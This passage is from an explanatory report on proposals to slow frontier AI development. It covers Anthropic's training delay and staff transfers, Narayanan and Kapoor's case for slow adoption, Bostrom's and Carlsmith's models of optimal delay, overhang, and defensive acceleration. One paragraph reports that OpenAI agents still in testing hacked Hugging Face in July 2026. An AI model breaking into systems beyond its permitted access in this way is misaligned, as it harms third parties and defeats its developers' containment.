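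The heads of the rival companies responded to Amodei's first essay within hours. On 12 September Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer formerly called xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but "the details need working through".

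Of the three promises, only Altman's was specific. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Amodei counts the White House accord of 29 September as progress towards embedding evaluators across the industry. None of this commits OpenAI, Google or Musk's company to a particular rate of progress.

### What Anthropic has done

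Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough by January. Lotz quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Research continues during the delay, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that customers can still use the current models.

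The company also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers will not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In the illustration above, this wait would delay each generation by about a week. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

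Two further measures limit the use of finished models. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The release pause gives the public more time before it has to adjust to new models, but it may also widen the gap between what Anthropic has and what outsiders know about. The restriction on employees and the embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture partly offset this.

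Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, most of them from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. According to The Straits Times, the six-week delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The transfers may prove more useful than the delay, since the staff are to stay in their new jobs indefinitely.

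### Whether Anthropic is acting in its own interest

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for a law. He wrote that their appeals would otherwise be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by an industry to get rules that favour itself. Anthropic's measures in November partly meet that challenge, but they came less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The debut raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the measures. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm, though we can't tell from one morning's trading why Amodei ordered it.

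His views on legislation are better evidence. He wants states to remain free, in most areas, to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does, and he thinks companies should stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have followed every regulation. A company that wanted lenient rules would usually ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but agrees with him on both points. Mandatory testing could still burden a newcomer more than Anthropic, although the June proposal would apply only to models above a compute threshold.

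A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made a more serious charge. Nolan reports that in November 2026 it published a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and some argued that it had brought the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement, which Amodei warns about. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which makes it harder to rely on Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. On the day of the stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

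Amodei's defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a successful company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that after a few of these messages, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a leader also speeds up the whole field.

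Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to compete on both safety and building superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei admits this and answers only that the effect is weaker. The recruits' messages suggest that rivals notice Anthropic's practices, but they don't show that the improvement in safety outweighs the acceleration.

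### Whether pacing is slow enough

Other critics accept that Amodei is sincere but think he is asking for too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He first took Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

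Amodei answers that China limits how far American companies can slow down. He wrote in September that if they slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would overtake them and endanger national security. But this limit also affects his own goal of an extra year or two for alignment. Companies in democracies could gain that much time by themselves only if their lead were at least as long. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too. Lifland complains that the November essay hardly mentions international coordination, although most of the extra time Amodei hopes for may depend on it. Judging by the history of workmen's compensation, even two years would be a short time for society to adapt.

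## The case that slow adoption already gives society time

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have decades to adapt even if nobody slows AI development. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. While Amodei and Kokotajlo want to control how fast models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how people use the models, because they expect usage to change slowly even if the models improve quickly.

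Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that the history of earlier tools is a good guide to its effects. They don't mean that those effects will be minor. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan has since compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. The word has still put off some readers, including the education writer Audrey Watters, who rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

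### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its economic effects into four stages. The examples and measures below mostly follow Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay.

| Stage | Example from software | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A language model that can write code | Benchmarks |
| Products | A coding agent | Trials of how much it helps users |
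| Early adoption | People making simple apps with it | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics |

Methods can improve quickly, although researchers tend to work on the same fashionable ideas and good hardware is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time.

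Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where companies could not safely put thousands of unproven cars at once. Tests can also overstate how well a product works. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses.

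Much of what a worker knows is also tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An accounts clerk may know which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and which manager can approve an exception. AI developers cannot collect such knowledge from the internet and may have to gather it separately in each firm, where privacy rules can make this harder.

Employers need reliability as well as ability. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and succeeds at the same ones every time, an employer can hand those over, but if it fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that his team had tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

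A developer can offer a new product to hundreds of millions of people immediately, but the 2025 guide argues that "deployment is not diffusion", since people still have to find uses for it, change their habits and learn when not to trust it. In medicine, finance and other fields where errors do serious harm, regulators and liability law slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of system that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

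Adaptation takes longest because it requires people to reorganise their work together. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which took about 40 years. Laws and public bodies can take even longer to change. American air traffic control relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has not really begun, even in software.

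### Software as a test case

Software engineers adopted AI early and need no licence to use it, so if AI could transform a profession quickly, theirs should be among the first. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software the team can take responsibility for. AI has mostly sped up the writing. The paper cites research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

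Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code made up perhaps a third of the original work. If AI did that third instantly, a project would take two-thirds as long, and a team could finish at most 50% more projects in the same time. Larger gains would require AI to take over some of the deciding and delivering too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI explains many of the layoffs companies have blamed on it. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies filing mass-layoff notices to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, so the true number could be higher. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because firms that need fewer people usually just hire more slowly.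 They cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI has slowed employment growth among software engineers by about three percentage points a year. That is a large effect for one profession, though employment was still growing.

### Resilience instead of limits on development

If AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people use it, governments can focus on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, in which they include preparing beforehand. For example, they would improve spam filters, browser warnings and staff training to counter AI-written phishing emails, because a request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. These defences also work against attackers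 who do not use AI.

They also want a free press, stronger safety nets, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. Most of this would be useful whichever forecast is right. They admit that encouraging competition and the open release of models might not be, because it would make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone built one. They would encourage both cautiously and be ready to change course.

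They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, and training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so they expect enforcement to become steadily more intrusive. Restrictions would also leave society dependent on a few companies. If someone stole one of those companies' models, people who had relied on the restrictions would have no other defence.

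In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government measure becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Amodei's proposed power to block a training run would go through Congress, but it would act on undemonstrated harms and often restrict people not directly responsible for them. Kapoor and Narayanan are less critical of voluntary testing before a release, which they think could give defenders useful time.

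A slowdown is different from nonproliferation, since a waiting period, for example, would leave every existing model available to everyone. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to slowing capabilities too. In June 2026, three months before Amodei's first essay on pacing, they wrote that using norms, law and policy to keep people accountable for AI's work was "a much more resilient way to control the speed of AI impacts". If a hospital must have a doctor sign each diagnosis, for instance, it will change at a speed that doctors can manage, however good the model becomes.

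This policy requires a great deal from institutions that are already slow. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done little to build resilience, and they blame this partly on veto points that have accumulated over decades. Politicians are tempted to restrict a few AI companies because the executive can do it alone, while resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Ogburn found that similar obstacles long delayed workmen's compensation. Governments would have time to overcome these obstacles if AI spread slowly over decades, but the slow pace would not give them any particular reason to start.

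### Adaptation buffers

Others argue for adaptation without assuming that AI will spread slowly. In a 2024 paper on societal adaptation, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues sort possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. To deal with faked election videos, for example, a legislature could punish people who make them, broadcasters could check footage before showing it, and a court could order a new vote. The researchers argue that controlling development gets harder as more companies can build advanced AI. They present adaptation as a complement to such controls, so a government could accept their argument and still slow the development of the most advanced AI.

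In April 2025 Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and former OpenAI board member, described a more limited way in which society gets time to adapt. The first company to reach a new capability usually spends heavily on it, but the cost then falls until almost anyone can afford it. She calls the period in between an adaptation buffer. If the best model became able to help design a dangerous virus this year, and a free model could do the same a year later, governments would have that year to make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

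Toner shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about nonproliferation, but her buffers are far shorter than the decades they expect the economy to take to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier models and widely available ones at a few months at most. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Slowing the leading companies would delay the start of a buffer, but would lengthen it only if their imitators slowed too. Outsiders can use the time only if they know the capability exists, which is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators and Plan A's published research.

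### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

An AI agent might learn a firm's procedures by reading its files and questioning its staff, then write the software to connect itself to the firm's old systems. If so, AI could do much of the slow work that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Scott Alexander disputes six of their claims, beginning with slow diffusion, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, points out that Anthropic's coding agent has written about 90% of its own code.

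Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped to replace their steam engines with electric ones and change nothing else, and that this failed. He adds that many barriers have nothing to do with software. A new treatment may need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and a more capable model cannot make the patients' diseases progress faster. This argument is persuasive for medicine, courts and licensed professions, but less so for ordinary office work, where the main barriers are habit and lack of knowledge, and an agent might reduce both.

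Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people working with AI to keep outperforming AI alone, which would give employers a reason to retain human workers. The 2026 critique calls this roughly true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in what a person can do with it. It gives the example of chess, where former world champion Garry Kasparov long maintained that a player with a computer could beat the best computer, but by about 2013 the human partner added nothing.

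*AI as Normal Technology* had already treated chess as an exception because it rewards fast calculation and most work does not. The critique replies that predicting protein shapes doesn't depend on fast calculation either. People had reached about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. One scientific problem doesn't show what will happen in most jobs, but it shows that human performance can be well below what is possible in a task very unlike chess.

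### Competition between adopters

A law firm that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may lose its clients to a new firm that used AI from the start. Competition could therefore push AI through an industry faster than its existing firms can adapt. It could also tempt them to hand decisions to AI before it is ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply mainly to the second danger. Companies in meatpacking, mining and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators held them responsible for the harm. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out worse, because harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow. Their analysis excludes military AI.

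These examples show that a government can stop firms from competing through carelessness. They provide little evidence about the first danger, since a regulator would have no safety reason to stop a careful new firm from bankrupting a slow one. The slow firm's staff would need other work just as soon as if the new firm had been careless.

### Harm that does not wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. His *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on government intervention, in which they concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. A criminal gang can use AI without going through procurement or getting a regulator's approval.

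Kapoor and Narayanan therefore defend their view of safety with a separate argument, that defenders can benefit from AI more than attackers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders used them to repair their own systems, which they could examine more closely than outsiders could. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect this to happen smoothly with AI, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. Even a few extra months could matter for these institutions and systems. Anthropic repaired its own systems during its six-week delay, which suggests that slowing development and building resilience are compatible.

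OpenAI's July 2026 incident is harder to fit into their account. The guide says that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed". But the agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing and no customer had adopted them, so slow adoption could not have helped. Better containment might have stopped them, and Narayanan and Kapoor have always favoured such controls.

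### What would count against the view

Almost no news about AI models could disprove a theory that AI's effects will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their theory, and that its central claim is "almost tautological" to many readers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that their argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change greater than those that came before.

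They have made some testable predictions, including that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the critique, both predictions are already false or soon will be. But they matter more for the argument about control than for the one about speed, since an AI could forecast elections very well even if most offices took twenty years to reorganise.

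Evidence about speed would have to come from the later stages. *AI as Normal Technology* identifies the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure, and its authors had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks when they wrote it. The paper would be wrong about the limits that safety imposes if hospitals, banks and courts widely let AI decide important cases without human review within a few years. Its account would also be hard to defend in software if the number of finished products began to grow as fast as the number of lines of code, or if employment collapsed while demand for software grew.

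Recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to upset their forecast, and the guide admits that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished studies but made little progress on the research questions. Amodei, however, wrote in September that this process was already starting. Narayanan expects no sudden loss of jobs even if Amodei is right, because the barriers to using AI would remain. The decisive evidence against the thesis would therefore be rapid economic change after such a breakthrough.

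A calm labour market before then cannot decide the matter, since even in Plan A's scenario mass unemployment comes only in the 2030s.

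## The case against deliberate delay

Narayanan and Kapoor think a slowdown is mostly unnecessary. Other opponents think it would do harm, even if AI is about to change society very quickly. Their most basic objection is that people would die waiting for cures that AI could have found.

### Lives and income lost while waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a heart operation that may kill the patient at once, for a disease that will certainly kill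 the patient later if left untreated.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

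That result depends mostly on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The model also doesn't account for who gets the extra years. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the share of people who die, so the same calculation would favour killing 97% of humanity if the other 3% could each live for 1,400 years.

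He then allows for waiting. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some people die in the meantime. The best delay depends on the initial risk of extinction and on how much of the remaining risk researchers can remove each year:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
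| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and falls steadily but not quickly. If researchers make almost no progress, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if they progress very fast, they soon finish. Someone who puts the initial risk at 50% and expects it to fall by 10% a year should want to wait about nine years, close to Plan A's decade. A person can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still support Plan A.

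In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks Bostrom's argument uses too high a death rate. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% annual chance of dying, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 60 million, or 0.75% of the population, which is consistent with Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

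This correction makes the best delay much longer. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of delay then reduces the risk by two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, though a failed launch would have killed some of them anyway. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is only eight months. With Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75%, Bostrom's formula gives about eleven years. That is probably too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but Carlsmith's figure is better for delays of a few years.

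Bostrom's other adjustments can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it falls to zero. The best date also differs from person to person. A terminally ill patient has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy teenager has time to wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a government that gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor should move faster than his averages suggest.

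None of these models accounts for the harm of a difficult transition. If superintelligence put most people out of work and society took ten years to recover, those years would make up less than 1% of a 1,400-year life. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that most people already use devices they don't understand, and that AI could explain the world better. That is a fair answer about devices, but a better explanation of the world would not be enough for people who have lost their occupations.

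Delay would also reduce income. If AI raised economic growth by one percentage point a year, a country that waited ten years for it would from then on be almost 10% poorer than if it had not waited. Bostrom adds that a pause could cause a recession and make people fight harder over what they have. The loss would be smaller under proposals that leave existing models in use, because firms could keep finding new ways to use them.

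Caution may have led to deaths in the past. Grace writes that the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many a vaccine would have saved. Grace uses the case to show that societies often slow down valuable technologies. She also lists the hope of living to see a utopia among the less altruistic reasons for opposing a slower pace. Bostrom has since formally defended that hope on behalf of everyone now alive.

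### Counting future generations

Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he doesn't claim this is the right view overall. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that the reachable universe could support an enormous number of happy people, so a vast number of possible lives are lost each year before humanity settles it.

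Despite this apparent reason to hurry, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should care about making technological progress safe rather than fast. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only a small part of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

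Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people, but he does not accept unlimited delay. Humanity faces other threats to its survival, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and he puts the risk from them at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would end those threats and ordinary deaths as well, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects researchers to manage that quite easily for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He criticises campaigners who would keep AI on hold until someone proves it safe, because waiting makes humanity less safe once each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by less than the other threats add.

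### Frequent releases

Some opponents of a pause argue that people can adapt only to AI they have seen. OpenAI defended its policy of gradual release on these grounds in 2023. If a company releases a series of slightly better models, people learn what each can do and legislators can respond before the next arrives. Bostrom warns that a pause could deprive the world of this chance to "learn from and adapt to living with weaker AI systems".

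The early history of chatbots supports the argument. Programmers could use OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, but few schools or governments paid attention. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which anyone could try for free. Within four months, teachers were arguing about homework and the Future of Life Institute was calling for a pause.

But noticing a technology is only the start of adapting to it. Frequent releases help most when each improvement is small and people have time to respond before the next one, which is an argument for limiting how fast models improve.

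The policy also works only if the public can use models close to the best that exist. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest of these could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report drew on more than two dozen sources.

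People outside the companies are therefore adapting to weaker AI than the companies already have. If development continues in private, the gap will grow, and a later release could force people to adjust to several generations of progress at once. Slowing development would let the public catch up if releases continued. OpenAI's argument is a good one against secrecy and sudden leaps, but it gives no reason to oppose slowing development while releases continue.

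### What happens when a pause ends

If a pause stopped companies from training better models, chips and algorithms could still improve. AI researchers call this accumulated progress an overhang, and companies could use all of it once the pause ended. Bostrom fears that this would cause explosive advances, "riskier than if AI had advanced at a steadier pace throughout".

The overhang could be large. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the same chips would do the work of eight times as many, before counting any new chips. A pause would probably slow these improvements too, since fewer people would be working on them, with less compute for experiments.

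*Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple possibilities for what would follow a two-year pause. Companies might resume at their old rate, so every later model would arrive two years late, or they might jump straight to where they would have been without the pause. According to the essay, the truth lies somewhere between the two. Progress in AI normally leads to further progress, and AI Impacts argues that a pause would interrupt this, making a complete catch-up less likely.

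Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) considers a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress during which hardware keeps improving, followed by a complete repeal. Heninger looked for other technologies that had jumped forward in such circumstances and found none. This makes a jump in AI after a ban less plausible, but governments have rarely banned a technology while its components kept improving, so there may be few cases to find.

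A large jump in capability might not cause an equally large jump in use. Schools and employers would have spent the pause getting used to existing models. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms need decades to reorganise, two years of progress arriving at once would hardly affect employment figures. But if an agent can learn an office's procedures in a few weeks, two years of job losses could come at once. Engineers would have difficulty either way, because they would face much more capable models without having studied the ones in between.

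Governments could reduce the danger by lifting restrictions gradually. Plan A's reversibility principle deals with the same problem by letting each side destroy the other's accumulated chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, argues that a pause does not give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. It proposes caps on R&D compute, which a government could tighten as AI approached a dangerous level. Lifland prefers this kind of limit on development. The post also proposes taxing the deployment of models above a certain capability, which could slow job losses more directly than a cap.

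Bostrom would save most of the delay for the end. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause before deploying it fully. Researchers could then study the system itself and use its abilities to help them. He expects safety to improve very quickly for weeks or months, still quickly for about a year, and more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

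His timing makes sense for engineers but would do little to help society. People would have less time with the weaker models that came first, and a company would then keep the most powerful one out of public view, much as Mills describes. The company would also have to pause when its model was most valuable, and if it gave in to commercial pressure, AI would have developed quickly with no pause at the end.

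### Who would control the limits

Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power. He thinks a single country could largely avoid this. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise judge each company's evidence of safety while the companies stayed separate and kept competing.

An international regulator would find this much harder. To decide whether a new American model was safe, its inspectors might need to see American algorithms. If some inspectors were Chinese or secretly worked for China, the United States would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps into a hidden Chinese project. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing their methods, but that might lead them to merge their work into a single project. Alternatively, one country could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else. Either arrangement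 could give very few people control of the world's most powerful AI.

Some limits would also require intrusive surveillance. Carlsmith thinks any system capable of ruling out secret research on algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself". Bostrom gives a similar warning about enforcement and adds that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the military.

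Limits could also favour incumbents. If a government froze every company's R&D compute at its current level, today's leaders would stay ahead and newcomers could never grow. Regulators could avoid this by giving small developers more room, but they would then have to decide how quickly each company was allowed to catch up.

Carlsmith replies that unrestrained development concentrates power too. A company or country that won a race to superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else, and slower progress would give legislatures time to strengthen checks on it. He suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do and setting expiry dates for their powers. He is still unsure whether restraint would reduce concentration of power overall.

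The danger depends heavily on what governments restrict. A waiting period at a few companies requires far less surveillance than a worldwide ban on algorithm research. A rule that a doctor must sign each diagnosis requires no control over research, so governments that care mainly about adaptation can avoid most of these risks.

Bostrom is also less worried when a leading company slows down on its own and uses some of its lead to work on safety. This requires no new agency, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly this kind of pause, and its length shows how little time this approach may provide.

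### Speeding up defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative in late 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Societies would speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, instead of slowing all technology. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the general problem as how to benefit from science "while supplying safety sufficient to ensure a healthy, flourishing civilization".

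A country can improve its defences without an international agreement. If it filters the air in its schools, its children are safer from an engineered virus whatever other governments do. The country also does not need a regulator with power over the whole AI industry, so improving defences avoids much of what worries Carlsmith.

But defenders often work more slowly than attackers. Someone can copy a model to thousands of computers in a day, while fitting air filters in every school takes years. In January 2025 Buterin himself suggested that, as well as building defences, governments prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, to give people more time to get ready. His defences also protect people mainly from attacks and disease. They would do little for an accountant whose employer had switched to AI, or for a court with more cases than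 its judges could hear.

Defensive technology also makes delay less harmful. Carlsmith points out that the case for slowing down would be stronger if weaker AI tools reduced deaths or pandemic risk in the meantime. Bostrom similarly argues that if people became confident that treatments would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for superintelligence would involve a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A government could therefore fund AI research on ageing and vaccines while limiting the most capable general models. Carlsmith doubts, however, that specialised tools would bring as many of the benefits as some campaigners hope.

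### Carlsmith's case for having brakes

Another objection is that restraint is futile because China would race ahead. Carlsmith thinks calling the race a prisoner's dilemma makes the incentives sound worse than they are, because racing is not always the better choice. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival races, you should race too. But if your rival holds back, racing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you should probably hold back too.

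Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that assumes its rival will cheat may bring about the race it fears. The argument works only if both governments believe the danger is real, and Carlsmith acknowledges that one of them may not.

He concludes that governments should develop the ability to slow AI down, which he calls "building the brakes", and use it if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years. He considers a few years of effective international limits possible but difficult in the real world, and doubts that governments could maintain them for decades. He would accept ending a slowdown while a significant risk from AI remained if continuing it had become more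 dangerous than ending it.

Carlsmith's essay is mainly about losing control of AI. He guesses that mass unemployment and other social problems would strengthen the case for restraint, but he does not estimate by how much.

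## How fast earlier technologies spread, and how fast AI is spreading

People on both sides of the argument about slowing AI appeal to history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades because electricity did, while many supporters of a slowdown say AI is spreading faster than anything before it. Both claims have supporting evidence because they concern different measures of spread. A technology can reach a country and win users quickly but still take decades to change how those users work.

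### Two centuries of data

The best-known estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers the spread of 15 technologies, including steamships, electricity and the internet, to 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

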